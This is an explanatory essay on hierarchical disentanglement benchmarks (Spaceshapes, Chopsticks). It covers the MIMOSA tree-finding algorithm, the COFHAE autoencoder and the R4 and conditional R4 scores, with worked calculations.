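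Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest that showing fewer sliders could make a representation much easier to understand, if the hierarchy itself is comprehensible. The idea builds on a user study by Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, in which people used sliders and radio buttons connected to a model's representation to reproduce a target image or curve. On dSprites, participants solved 75% of the problems when the sliders controlled the true factors and 15% when they controlled the dimensions of a plain autoencoder. The paper adds that a representation with 100 dimensions may be beyond anyone's working memory unless people need to consider only a few at a time. A hierarchy would allow this. The results show that people need sliders with clear meanings, but not how much it helps to hide inactive ones, because none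 of the models in the study had nested sliders.

*Discond-VAE* (Choi, Hwang and Kang, 2020), a precursor with a shallower tree, divided continuous factors into "public" ones, which vary in every class, and "private" ones, which vary only within a class. Its test set, CondSprites, has 7,680 squares and 7,680 ellipses taken from dSprites. Size and orientation vary for both shapes, horizontal position varies only for squares, and vertical position varies only for ellipses. This dependence is weaker than the jet's because a square in CondSprites still has a vertical position, though a fixed one, whereas a moon has no jet length. Ross and Doshi-Velez call this work the closest to theirs, and extend it to trees of any depth that an algorithm can infer from the data.

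### Merging up and pushing down

Anyone who builds a benchmark of this kind must decide where in the tree each continuous variable belongs, and the images do not settle it. Every shape in Spaceshapes has exactly one variable of its own. One could replace phase, shine and angle with a single variable at the top of the tree that changes the moon's phase if the shape is a moon, the star's shine if it is a star, and the ship's angle if it is a ship. Ross and Doshi-Velez call this merging up. One could also push position down, so that moons, stars and ships each have their own x and y. All three trees generate the same images:

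| Tree | At the root | Under moon | Under star | Under ship | Under jet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | x, y | phase | shine | angle | length | 6 |
| Merged up | x, y, one variable for all shapes | none | none | none | length | 4 |
| Pushed down | none | x, y, phase | x, y, shine | x, y, angle | length | 10 |

The rows differ in their total number of variables, but not in how many are active for a given image. A moon has three active variables in every row, and a ship with a jet has four. Jet length has to stay where it is, because a merge needs one variable from each option and the option without a jet has none. Variables could be pushed down further than they are in the table. For example, the ship's angle could become two variables, one for ships with a jet and one for ships without.

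Ross and Doshi-Velez treat these trees as nearly equivalent. When the shape and the jet are fixed, each true variable still matches exactly one variable of the rearranged tree, so none are mixed together. On the control panel, a merge or a push moves a slider into or out of a nested box without changing the radio buttons or what the slider does to the picture. A user would notice only that some labels change with the radio buttons. Ross and Doshi-Velez leave the most natural placement to future work, and they designed their main scores to ignore differences in placement.

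That is a reasonable choice if the question is whether a network has separated the variables, but it is less satisfactory if a dimension should also mean the same thing everywhere. Moving a moon to the right and moving a star to the right look like the same change, but a network that has pushed position down has in effect learned "right" three times, once for each shape. A merged-up dimension combines different changes, such as turning a ship and changing a moon's phase.

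Other definitions of disentanglement support this view. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from transformations of the world, such as moving an object sideways or changing its colour. A representation is disentangled if it splits into parts that each respond to only one kind of transformation. Sideways movement is one transformation whatever the shape, so it should have one part. A part can have several dimensions, but the three copies of x would not qualify as a single part if changing the shape is also a transformation. Turning a moon into a star would move the value from one copy to another, so position would not be independent of shape. Merging up conflicts with *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), which requires that changing a dimension that encodes size change only the object's size. A merged-up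 dimension meets this requirement within any one shape but not across shapes.

Networks produce both arrangements. Discond-VAE uses one set of private dimensions for every class, so in CondSprites the same dimension can hold horizontal position for squares and vertical position for ellipses, which is a merge up by design. When Choi and colleagues trained the model on dSprites, where every factor is shared, the private dimensions came to represent shared factors, which is close to a push down. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a model with no designed tree. Increasing one group of latent dimensions rotated the object in every category, while the effects of changing another group depended on the category. For a strawberry, the texture became smoother or the stripes changed.

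A test from neuroscience could distinguish the trees. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* measures whether a variable has an abstract format by training a linear decoder under some conditions and testing it under unseen ones. In Spaceshapes, one would train a decoder to predict x from the representations of moons and test it on stars. The decoder should work if the shapes share one x, but should fail if each shape has its own, because the dimension it was trained on is inactive for stars. This test would detect a push down but not a merge up, since a star has no phase for the decoder to predict.

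How much the objection matters depends on the use, which the benchmark's scores don't take into account. A merged or pushed-down tree would matter little to a doctor who looks at one subtype of diabetes at a time, as long as the labels were right, but it would matter a lot to someone who wants to learn about a factor in one group of patients and apply the lesson to another.

### The argument from description length

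Why expect a network, or anyone, to prefer a hierarchy to a flat list? Ross and Doshi-Velez offer an argument from minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Suppose that 7/8 of the examples in a data set lie on a curve, so that one number locates each of them, and that the other 1/8 need eight numbers. A flat code must give every example the same number of slots, so it needs eight. With 32-bit numbers that costs 8 × 32 = 256 bits per example. A hierarchical code sends one bit to say which kind of example is coming and then only the numbers that kind needs:

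$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 8\cdot 32 + \tfrac{7}{8}\cdot 1\cdot 32 + 1 = 32 + 28 + 1 = 61 \text{ bits}.$$

The decoder also takes up space, but its share becomes negligible with enough examples. Ross and Doshi-Velez conjecture that hierarchical representations might emerge by themselves from training that minimises description length, at least for data of this kind, but their own algorithms do not minimise it.

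The example is chosen to make the gap large, and the gap for Spaceshapes is much smaller. Its images need 3 numbers five times out of six and 4 the rest of the time, which averages about 3.17 numbers, or 101 bits. Shape and jet add about 2 bits, for a total of 103. A flat code with four slots would need at least 128 bits, so the saving is about a fifth, compared with three quarters in the example.

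The argument also gives no reason to prefer one of the trees in the table above over another. Merging up and pushing down leave the number of active variables on each path unchanged, so the description length per example is the same. A pushed-down decoder may well be longer, because it has to learn position three times, but the argument does not count the decoder's length. Ross and Doshi-Velez accept that a formal version could probably identify a hierarchy only up to these rearrangements. It also would not determine which variables belong inside a group, where the re-mixing theorem of Locatello and colleagues still applies.

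In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), treating an SAE as a way to send activation vectors in as few bits as possible. For one SAE on the language model GPT-2, with 65 of its 25,000 latents active at a time and 7 bits for each active value, they calculate that this takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, though the SAE's version is only approximate. They point out that arranging latents in trees could reduce the number of bits further, since a child's value doesn't need to be sent when its parent is inactive.

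Some evidence from outside toy data supports the premise that different examples need different numbers of variables. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) proposes that image data sets consist of separate pieces, each with its own dimension (the count of numbers needed to locate a point on it). According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), that work found that the estimated dimension varied between classes in several image data sets. However, pieces of different dimension need not form a tree, and estimating how many variables a class has does not identify them.

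### One tree, one choice per group

Ross and Doshi-Velez note that their framework covers only trees and allows only one categorical variable per group. They suggest that an extension could allow several categorical variables per group, or a graph in which a group can have more than one parent, so that an example follows several paths at once.

Small changes to Spaceshapes would run into these limits. Suppose any shape could have a ring of varying width. Shape and ring are separate choices, but the root can hold only one. The tree could have a copy of the ring choice, with its width, under each of the three shapes, or it could merge shape and ring into a single variable with six values. Or suppose that only stars and ships had an angle, and only moons and stars had a halo of varying width. A tree could hold a single angle variable by first separating moons from the shapes that turn, but it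 would then need two halo width variables, one for moons and one for stars. Grouping moons with stars instead would require only one halo width variable but two angle variables. The diabetes example has the same difficulty, because a patient can have diabetes and another disease at once, each with its own variables.

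## Chopsticks, line segments with hierarchies of any depth

Spaceshapes has a single fixed tree with at most two choices along any path. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's other benchmark, Chopsticks, the depth of the tree is adjustable. Each example is a time series of 64 numbers that plots as a straight line or a line with breaks. The variables are slopes and intercepts (the heights at which segments start), and a line with more breaks has more variables.

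The program takes a variant and a maximum depth, and builds each example as follows.

1. It draws a segment across all 64 points. In the "slope" variant the segment starts at zero and has a random slope between −0.01 and 0.01 per point. In the "intercept" variant it is flat, at a random height between −0.2 and 0.2. The "both" variant draws a slope and an intercept and adds them. The "either" variant flips a fair coin and uses only one.
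2. It decides at random whether to chop the segment. With $d$ levels left, the chance of a chop is $1-2^{-(d-1)}$.
3. If it chops, it makes a new segment of half the length by the same procedure, with one level fewer, and adds it to the second half of the existing one.

Because step 3 calls the procedure again, the program may chop the new segment too. The recursion ends when one level remains, since the formula then gives a zero chance of another chop. The program chops only the right-hand part, so a line at depth 3 can break after 32 points and again after 48.

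Here is an example from the "both" variant at depth 2. Suppose the program draws a slope of 0.005 and an intercept of 0.1, and the coin flip, which is fair at this depth, comes up "chop". It then draws a slope of −0.008 and an intercept of −0.15 for the new 32-point segment:

| Point | First segment | Added segment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | none | 0.100 |
| 31 | 0.255 | none | 0.255 |
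| 32 | 0.260 | −0.150 | 0.110 |
| 63 | 0.415 | −0.398 | 0.017 |

The line climbs for 32 points, jumps down, and then falls gently. Four numbers determine all 64 values, but two would be enough without the chop. In the "slope" variant, the line would bend at the midpoint without a jump, because the added segment always starts at zero.

### How often the lines break

Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the chop probabilities so that an example would be equally likely to stop at each level. Their printed formula does this at depth 2, where half the lines stay whole and half break once, but not at greater depths. At depth 3, the first chop has probability 3/4 and the second 1/2, so 1/4 of the lines stay whole, 3/8 break once and 3/8 break twice. At depth 4 the shares are 1/8, 7/32, 21/64 and 21/64, so whole lines become rare as the tree gets deeper. Chopping with probability $1-1/d$ would have given equal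 shares at any depth.

The mismatch is mild at depth 3, the greatest depth the experiments used. The experiments' code also differed slightly from the printed version because it had to save the ground truth, so the actual proportions may have been different.

### How big the trees are

In the "slope", "intercept" and "both" variants, the only choice at each level is whether to chop, so the tree is a chain. At depth 3 it has three nodes, for whole lines, lines with one break and lines with two breaks. The "either" variant branches because each new segment can have a slope or an intercept. There are 2 kinds of whole line, 4 kinds with one break (slope then slope, slope then intercept, and so on) and 8 kinds with two breaks. That makes 14 nodes at depth 3, compared with 6 at depth 2.

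Each node corresponds to a surface in the space of all possible 64-number series. In the "slope" variant, unbroken lines are all multiples of one fixed ramp, so they lie along a straight line in that space. A break adds a multiple of a second fixed ramp, which is zero for the first 32 points, so lines with one break fill a flat sheet. The sheet contains the straight line because a break with an added slope of zero leaves the series unchanged. In every variant, the surfaces are flat, and those with fewer variables lie inside those with more. An algorithm can use this nesting to find the tree without labels.

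### Scoring a recovered tree

Ross and Doshi-Velez use H-error, purity and coverage to check whether an algorithm found the right tree and put each example in the right place on it. This can be done before testing whether a network has separated the variables.

H-error is the number of edits needed to turn the true tree into the recovered one, where an edit inserts, deletes or relabels a node. Both trees are first converted to a common form, so that merging variables up or pushing them down adds no edits. This form replaces each group's variables with a single label, the smallest total number of continuous variables on any path through the group. In Spaceshapes, the moon group gets the label 3 whether x and y sit at the root or under the moon. The root, the stars and the ships also get 3, and the group for ships with a jet gets 4. The procedure then sorts the branches, so their order rarely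 matters, and counts edits with a standard algorithm.

In the "either" variant at depth 3, missing one of the eight deepest surfaces counts as one deletion. H-error is 0 when the trees match and has no upper limit, so an error of 2 is small for a tree of 14 nodes but severe for a tree of 2. The labels also omit the identity of the variables, so H-error does not distinguish the "slope" and "intercept" variants at depth 3, which have the same common form, a chain labelled 1, 2, 3.

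Purity covers part of that gap by measuring how well examples are assigned to the tree. Each recovered leaf is matched to the true leaf that most of its examples come from, and purity is the fraction of all examples that belong to their matched leaf. If one recovered leaf holds 900 examples that all share a true leaf, and another holds 100 of which 60 do, purity is 960/1,000, or 0.96. Purity does not penalise splitting, so an algorithm that cut every true leaf into ten pieces would still score 1, though its H-error would be large.

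Coverage is the share of training examples that the algorithm assigned. If it started with 1,250 examples and placed 1,000, coverage would be 0.8. The algorithm discards examples it cannot place, so without this score it could reach perfect purity by keeping only the easy cases.

### How MIMOSA finds the tree

Ross and Doshi-Velez designed the MIMOSA algorithm (Multi-manifold IsoMap On Smooth Autoencoder) to infer the tree from unlabelled data. Its output sets the structure of a second network, COFHAE, which learns the variables.

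MIMOSA begins with an ordinary autoencoder that compresses each example to a few numbers, somewhat more than the largest number of variables any example needs. For Spaceshapes it reduces 4,096 pixels to 7 numbers, so the later search for neighbouring points takes much less computation. The autoencoder has to be smooth, but the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, has a kink at zero that puts sharp corners into the surfaces. Ross and Doshi-Velez got much better results with Softplus, a rounded version of the same function.

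Next, MIMOSA applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to each point's 40 nearest neighbours to find the directions along which they vary most. It then drops the worst-fitting third of the neighbours and repeats the calculation. It keeps the fewest directions that together explain at least 95% of the variance, provided the next direction is at least four times weaker than the last one kept. This should give one direction for a point on a line and two for a point on a sheet.

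Surfaces then grow outward from single points. A neighbour joins if it has the same number of directions and its directions point almost the same way. *S-Isomap++* (2017), a method for separating several surfaces in streaming data, uses the same idea, that neighbours on one surface have nearly parallel tangent planes. For two lines, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, so the threshold of 0.99 that MIMOSA used on Chopsticks allows about 8 degrees. Beyond the starting point's own neighbours, a point joins only if at least five of its neighbours have already joined and match its directions. This rule comes from *Contagion Dynamics for Manifold Learning* (2020). In that paper, Mahler found that spreading rules of this type could, under certain conditions, recover structure from noisy data where Isomap failed.

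In Chopsticks, lines need to be grouped by direction rather than clustered by distance. Whole lines lie in the middle of the sheet of broken ones, so the nearest neighbour of a broken line may well be a whole one, and no method that uses only distance will separate the two kinds.

The nesting also tends to make MIMOSA split a sheet into pieces on either side of a line that runs through it, because the neighbourhoods of the sheet's points there fill up with points from the line. MIMOSA therefore has a merging step that compares the edges of pieces with equal numbers of directions and joins those whose edges match closely enough. It then discards any remaining piece with under 2% of the data.

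MIMOSA builds the tree last. For each pair of surfaces with different numbers of directions, it measures the average distance from points on the smaller one to the nearest point on the larger one, then divides this by the typical spacing between neighbours on the larger one. If the ratio is 10 or less, MIMOSA treats the larger surface as enclosing the smaller. For example, if neighbours on a sheet are 0.01 apart, a line whose points are on average 0.008 from the sheet has a ratio of 0.8 and counts as inside it, while a line 0.5 away has a ratio of 50 and does not. The enclosing surface becomes the child, because it needs all the variables of the smaller one plus others.

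MIMOSA attaches surfaces that enclose nothing to the root, and if there are several, the root gets no continuous variables of its own. So on Spaceshapes, MIMOSA always places x and y below the root. It reaches an H-error of zero there only because the score ignores where variables are in the tree.

### The results

Ross and Doshi-Velez ran MIMOSA five times on each of nine data sets. The table gives the averages and the number of surfaces in each data set.

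| Data set | Surfaces | Purity | Coverage | H-error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept, depth 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Slope, depth 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Both, depth 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Either, depth 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Intercept, depth 3 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Slope, depth 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Both, depth 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Either, depth 3 | 14 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 2.40 |
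| Spaceshapes | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

MIMOSA found the right tree on eight of the nine in every run, a good result for an algorithm that receives no labels and isn't told how many surfaces there are. But six of the eight Chopsticks variants are chains of just two or three nodes, and only the "either" variants test whether MIMOSA can find branches inside branches. It succeeded with 6 surfaces but fell short with 14, where it typically missed two or three of the eight deepest. Chopsticks can generate trees of any depth, but the table has no results for depth 4, where the "either" variant would have 30 surfaces.

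The 2% rule may be part of the explanation. If the printed chop formula is right, each of the deepest surfaces in the 14-node tree holds 3/64 of the data, about 4.7%, so MIMOSA would lose one whenever it failed to gather at least about half of that surface's points into one piece. Losing two or three surfaces this way would account for 9 to 14% of the data, but MIMOSA discarded 25%. It must also have dropped many points from surfaces it did find, probably near where surfaces meet.

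Coverage is the most useful of the three scores for real data, because it is the only one that does not require ground truth. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest tuning MIMOSA's settings to keep it high. The table gives this some support, since the only wrong tree had the lowest coverage, but the margin was small. The "both" variant at depth 3 had a coverage of 0.82 and a perfect tree. In their sensitivity tests, many settings traded purity against coverage, so tuning for coverage alone could put more points on the wrong surface without the user noticing. Small changes to the settings usually did little harm. Dropping the worst-fitting neighbours helped markedly on some data sets, as did requiring several neighbours to have joined, though most of the gain from that requirement came from raising it from one neighbour to two.

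### Other distributions, and noise

The nine data sets draw every variable uniformly and add no noise. Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried several departures from this.

MIMOSA coped well with changes to the distributions. It still found the right tree when they drew slopes and intercepts from non-uniform distributions, or kept them a minimum distance away from zero, which opens gaps in the surfaces. (Gaussian variables did hurt COFHAE, probably because independent Gaussians are so easy to re-mix.)

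They also tried overwriting the old slope or intercept after a chop instead of adding to it. Overwriting the slope did not affect MIMOSA. A whole line is then a broken line whose two slopes happen to be equal, so it still lies in the sheet, at a different angle. Overwriting the intercept can destroy the nesting. A whole line with a slope of 0.01 and an intercept of zero reaches 0.32 by point 32, but a new intercept can be at most 0.2, so no broken line can match it. MIMOSA's rule for building the tree requires such a match to be possible. This restricts the method, because simple cases in real data may not be limiting cases of complicated ones. For example, a patient without a disease may not resemble a patient with a vanishingly mild form of it.

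Noise was a bigger problem for MIMOSA, which got worse when Ross and Doshi-Velez added Gaussian noise to the lines. The size of the decline depended on the variant. The decline was largest on the surfaces with the fewest variables, and MIMOSA classified some one-variable surfaces as having two or three.

The fixed neighbourhood of 40 points probably explains why. At depth 2 in the "slope" variant, about 45,000 of the 90,000 training examples are whole lines, which all lie on one straight line in the data space, so 40 neighbours span less than a thousandth of its length. The same number of broken lines fills a sheet, where 40 neighbours span about 3% of the width. Noise equal to 1% of the width would only blur the sheet, but it would turn each neighbourhood on the straight line into a blob about as thick as it is long, with no single main direction.

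Part of this difficulty is specific to MIMOSA, and part would affect any method. In the same variant with noise of standard deviation 0.05 on every point, a broken line with an added slope of 0.005 is about 0.24 from the nearest whole line (the square root of the summed squared differences), or nearly five standard deviations. With an added slope of 0.001, the distance is only about 0.05, and no method could reliably detect the break. About a tenth of the broken lines are at least that close. A method that already knew the surfaces could therefore place most examples correctly at this noise level, so the hard part is finding the surfaces.

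Yan, Lai and Liao (2026), in *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, studied the unavoidable part of the error for surfaces that cross. They trained a network to remove noise from points on two line segments forming an X, and found that it moved points to the wrong segment most often near the crossing and almost never far from it. Their bound on the error has an extra term proportional to the share of the data near the crossings. The bound assumes surfaces with equal numbers of variables, so it doesn't cover a line inside a sheet, where no point on the line is far from the crossing. Every whole line in Chopsticks lies on the sheet of broken ones, so a noisy whole line always has two possible explanations, even if the simpler one is usually likelier.

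Other algorithms struggle here too. According to *ACEV* (2024), algorithms that learn a surface from its local directions assume that the data do not vary in any other direction. This is exactly true of Chopsticks but of almost no measured data. Newer methods relax the assumption but make others. Chen, Little and Narayan (2025), in *Robust Multi-Manifold Clustering via Simplex Paths*, connect neighbouring points into small triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) and look for paths across them that avoid sharp turns. Such paths exist within a surface but not between surfaces. Their method tolerates more noise and curvature than its competitors and can determine the number of surfaces. However, its guarantees require small noise and curvature and crossing angles that are not too small. It also assumes that all surfaces have the same, known number of variables, which Chopsticks violates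 by design.

*The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) divides benchmarks for the geometry of data into simple surfaces with known geometry and real data sets whose geometry researchers can estimate only coarsely. Chopsticks belongs to the first group. Its surfaces are flat even before the autoencoder processes them, its examples are plentiful, and each example lies exactly on its surface. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the simplest structures for clarity and list robustness to noise as future work. They note that better settings would help MIMOSA on noisy data, but that choosing them would require labels. The 2% rule does little harm when a program spreads 100,000 examples over a few surfaces, but in a set of patient records it would delete any disease subtype that affects fewer than 2% of patients.

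## Scoring a learned representation against a hierarchy

A network can score perfectly on H-error, purity and coverage by learning the right tree and putting every image on the right branch, yet still mix x, y and phase in the three dimensions it uses for moons. Detecting this mixing requires a score that compares individual dimensions with individual factors. Ross and Doshi-Velez built two: R4, for representations whose dimensions are always active, and a conditional version for hierarchical ones.

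Both scores ignore harmless differences in the order, range and direction of the dimensions. SAP requires a linear relationship between factor and dimension, but R4 accepts any invertible one, meaning that one can calculate the dimension from the factor and the factor from the dimension.

### The R4 score

For one factor $V_i$ and one dimension $Z_j$, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Train a model to predict the dimension from the factor alone, and measure its $R^2$ on examples held back from training. $R^2$ is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the target's variance, so perfect prediction gives 1 and always guessing the average gives 0.
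2. Do the same in the other direction, predicting the factor from the dimension.
3. Replace any negative result with 0, multiply the two, and take the square root.

$$R^2(V_i \leftrightarrow Z_j) = \sqrt{R^2(V_i \to Z_j)\; R^2(Z_j \to V_i)}$$

The models are gradient-boosted decision trees, which are flexible enough to follow curves, and each $R^2$ is an average over five random splits of the data. R4 then keeps the best dimension for each factor and averages over the factors:

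$$R^4(V,Z) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_i \max_j R^2(V_i \leftrightarrow Z_j).$$

The name is short for "right-representation $R^2$".

Each direction detects a different fault. Suppose x runs from −1 to 1 and a dimension stores only its absolute value. Then x predicts the dimension perfectly, but the dimension doesn't reveal the sign of x, so the reverse $R^2$ is 0 and so is the product. The opposite fault is a dimension that encodes too much, like the six-valued one that combined three shapes and two sizes and got a perfect MIG. For discrete targets, Ross and Doshi-Velez use a classifier's accuracy instead of $R^2$. The six-valued dimension predicts shape with accuracy 1, but shape predicts the dimension with accuracy only 1/2, because either size is possible. Shape therefore scores $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71. Size scores $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58, and the R4 score is the mean of the two, 0.64.

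A thoroughly entangled code still scores well above 0. When brightness and size are independent Gaussians and each dimension is an equal mixture of the two, every $R^2$ is 1/2, and so is R4. A score of 0.5 is therefore a poor result when there are only two factors.

Unlike MIG and SAP, R4 does not subtract the second-best dimension's score. Subtracting it makes sense if the factors are independent, since the dimension for one factor should then carry no information about another. In a tree, even a perfect representation cannot meet that condition, because a dimension for moon phase that is active only for moons also reveals whether the image shows a moon.

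### Three copies of x

R4 works poorly when dimensions switch on and off. Suppose a network trained on Spaceshapes has pushed x down the hierarchy, with separate copies for moons, stars and ships. Each copy equals x when its shape is present and 0 otherwise. The shapes are equally likely, and x is uniform between −1 and 1, so it has mean 0 and variance 1/3.

Start with the moon copy, $z_1$, and predict x from it. For moons the prediction is perfect. For the other two thirds of the images, $z_1$ is 0 and the best guess is the average of x, which is also 0. The squared error is then 0 for a third of the images and 1/3 on average for the rest, or 2/9 overall. So

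$$R^2(z_1 \to x) = 1 - \frac{2/9}{1/3} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

In the other direction, x does not reveal the shape. Given x, the copy equals x with probability 1/3 and is 0 with probability 2/3, so the best prediction is $x/3$. This misses by $2x/3$ for moons and by $x/3$ for the others, giving an average squared error of

$$\Big(\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac49 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac19\Big)\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac{2}{27}.$$

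The variance of $z_1$ is a third of the variance of x, or 1/9, so $R^2$ is $1 - (2/27)/(1/9) = 1/3$ again. The geometric mean of the two values is therefore also 1/3. The star and ship copies score the same, so the best match for x scores 1/3, even though the representation contains x in full for every image.

The score also depends on where 0, the value used for "inactive", falls in the copies' range. If the copies ran from 0 to 1 instead of around 0, that value would lie at the edge. Predicting x from a copy would still give an $R^2$ of 1/3, but predicting a copy from x would give only 1/9, and the score would fall to 0.19. Ross and Doshi-Velez point out that coding inactivity as 0 is an arbitrary choice that changes $R^2$.

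### The conditional version

Conditional R4 compares a factor with a dimension only on examples where both are active. It also lets several dimensions share the work of matching one factor, as long as no two of them are ever active together and between them they cover every example where the factor exists. The calculation works down the learned tree from the root. For a factor $V_i$ and a group of dimensions $g$,

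$$R_c^2(V_i,g) = \max_{j\in g}\,\max\Big(R^2\big(V_i \leftrightarrow Z_j \,\big|\, \mathrm{on}(V_i)\cap \mathrm{on}(g)\big),\; \sum_{g'\in \mathrm{children}(Z_j)} R_c^2(V_i,g')\,\frac{|\mathrm{on}(V_i)\cap\mathrm{on}(g')|}{|\mathrm{on}(V_i)|}\Big).$$

The left-hand term is the direct match with a dimension in the group. The sum applies only to categorical dimensions and weights the best match inside each branch by the share of the factor's examples in that branch.

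The root group contains only the choice of shape, which carries no information about position, so its direct match with the three copies of x is 0. Among the 20,000 moons, $z_1$ equals x, so both $R^2$ values are 1. Moons make up 1/3 of the images where x is active, so they contribute 1/3 to the sum over branches. Stars and ships also contribute 1/3 each, which brings the sum to 1. The score for x is the larger of the direct match and this sum, which is 1.

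The conditional score also helps with merged-up trees, because it compares the merged dimension with phase on moons only, where the match is perfect. If both trees are flat, conditional R4 reduces to R4.

The score's printed formula and its code weight branches differently. Suppose the network also split the ship's copy of x into one for ships with a jet and one for ships without. At every level, the printed weights divide by all the examples where x is active, so the ship branch contributes 1/3 × (1/6 + 1/6) = 1/9, and a perfect representation gets 7/9. Ross and Doshi-Velez's code, *metrics.py*, matches their stated definition. It rescales the weights within each choice to add up to 1, so the same representation gets 1.

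### COFHAE

MIMOSA produces a tree and a branch label for most training examples, but no usable dimensions, so a network called COFHAE (Conditionally Factorized Hierarchical AutoEncoder) learns them. Its encoder outputs one number for each continuous variable in the tree and one for each option of each choice. A softmax turns the numbers for each choice's options into shares that add up to 1. The network then multiplies every number below an option in the tree by that option's share. If an image gets a moon share of 0.98 and a ship share of 0.01, the ship's angle shrinks to a hundredth of its value. Jet length shrinks further, because the network also multiplies it by the share for having a jet. The decoder rebuilds the image from the resulting numbers.

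Training minimises a sum of the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the network's shares and MIMOSA's labels, and a penalty on dependence between dimensions. COFHAE differs from earlier methods in this penalty.

To measure dependence between code dimensions, FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih introduced along with their score, permutes each dimension separately across a batch, breaking any link between dimensions. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. The better the discriminator does, the more dependence there must be, so the autoencoder learns to produce codes that are harder to distinguish from shuffled ones.

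When the variables form a tree, this penalty penalizes the tree structure itself. No real code for Spaceshapes has both an active phase and an active angle, since no image shows both a moon and a ship. If each is active a third of the time, about a ninth of the shuffled codes will have both, and the discriminator will learn to spot them. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty only by blurring the distinction between shapes. COFHAE therefore shuffles each dimension only among the examples where it is active, so phases are shuffled among moons and angles among ships. Shuffled codes then keep the real pattern of active and inactive dimensions, and the discriminator can still detect, for instance, that x and phase are mixed among moons.

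This assumes that continuous variables are independent once the discrete choices are fixed. Ross and Doshi-Velez call that a major assumption, though a weaker one than independence across the whole data set. Shuffling also requires variables high in the tree to be independent of the discrete choices below them. If moons appeared mostly on the left and all shapes shared one x at the root, shuffling would move moons to the right, and the discriminator could detect this because phase is active. The benchmarks meet both conditions because they draw every variable independently. Independence would be a strong assumption for patients, whose symptoms tend to get worse together.

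### What COFHAE achieved

The main experiment ran COFHAE with MIMOSA's trees on all nine data sets, with five restarts each. For every restart, Ross and Doshi-Velez trained 27 versions with different settings, or 1,215 networks in all. They shortlisted the one-third of versions with the lowest error on MIMOSA's labels, then picked the one with the lowest reconstruction error. This selection used no ground truth, so it could also be done on real data.

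The baselines were a plain autoencoder, a VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE, and two methods that combine discrete and continuous dimensions, JointVAE and CascadeVAE. The last two received the true structure of the discrete variables, which COFHAE had to infer.

COFHAE had the highest conditional R4 on all nine data sets, both on average and in its best run. Its scores were nearly perfect on six: the four depth-2 versions of Chopsticks and the depth-3 "slope" and "intercept" versions. They were lower on Spaceshapes and on the depth-3 "both" and "either" versions. The baselines were usually much more entangled, though β-TCVAE, JointVAE and CascadeVAE came close to COFHAE in some cases. Varying the baselines' penalty strengths did not raise their scores to COFHAE's level. Stronger penalties often made them worse, and JointVAE did best at its weakest setting, as expected if the usual penalty works against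 learning a hierarchy.

Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest three causes for the weaker results. Groups with several continuous variables may allow re-mixing, the adversarial training may fail to converge, and MIMOSA may have made mistakes. Re-mixing cannot be the whole explanation, because COFHAE nearly solved the depth-2 "both" version, which also has two variables per group. The "either" version has only one variable per group, but MIMOSA missed parts of its tree and discarded a quarter of the data. On Spaceshapes, even networks trained directly on the true variables sometimes failed to converge.

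An ablation on the depth-2 "both" data measured the contribution of each part of COFHAE. The networks in it used the true tree and branch labels, so MIMOSA's errors did not affect the results.

- A flat autoencoder scored low. Adding the tree helped, and adding the labels helped further.
- With tree and labels in place, FactorVAE's penalty across the whole batch made no apparent difference.
- Replacing it with the penalty on active dimensions brought the score close to that of a network trained on the true variables.
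- Keeping that penalty but dropping the labels lost the gain.

The whole-batch penalty sometimes helped on the other data sets, but the conditional penalty tended to help more. The last item matters most for data without ground truth, because the labels must come from an algorithm such as MIMOSA, which struggles with noise.

These results are dated, with no baseline later than 2019 and no input larger than a 64-by-64 black-and-white image. Wang and colleagues describe Spaceshapes and MIMOSA in their survey, and say that methods designed for a hierarchy separate factors at different levels of abstraction much better than flat methods do. But later papers that train COFHAE, use Spaceshapes or report R4 are hard to find. The scores are still more relevant than the networks, because researchers still face the problem of variables that exist only for some examples.

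### Testing the scores themselves

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested whether scores work by applying them to a representation whose quality they knew in advance. They trained a hierarchical network with direct supervision to output the true variables, so its score should be near 1. They then compared six scores on four models and two data sets. Only R4 and conditional R4 were consistently near-perfect for the supervised model. DCI disentanglement came close, while MIG, SAP and the FactorVAE score failed this test.

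An exact copy of the variables that *spaceshapes.py* records scores only 0.42 for shape on MIG and at most 1/3 on SAP, because the jet label also carries information about shape. The label is 0 for moons and stars and 1 or 2 for ships, so it separates ships from the other shapes and carries 0.92 bits about shape, while the shape dimension carries 1.58. MIG subtracts the second-highest value from the highest and normalizes the difference, which gives (1.58 − 0.92)/1.58 = 0.42. SAP measures the gap in classifier accuracy between the two best dimensions. A classifier can identify the shape two times out of three from the jet label alone, so the gap is at most 1/3.

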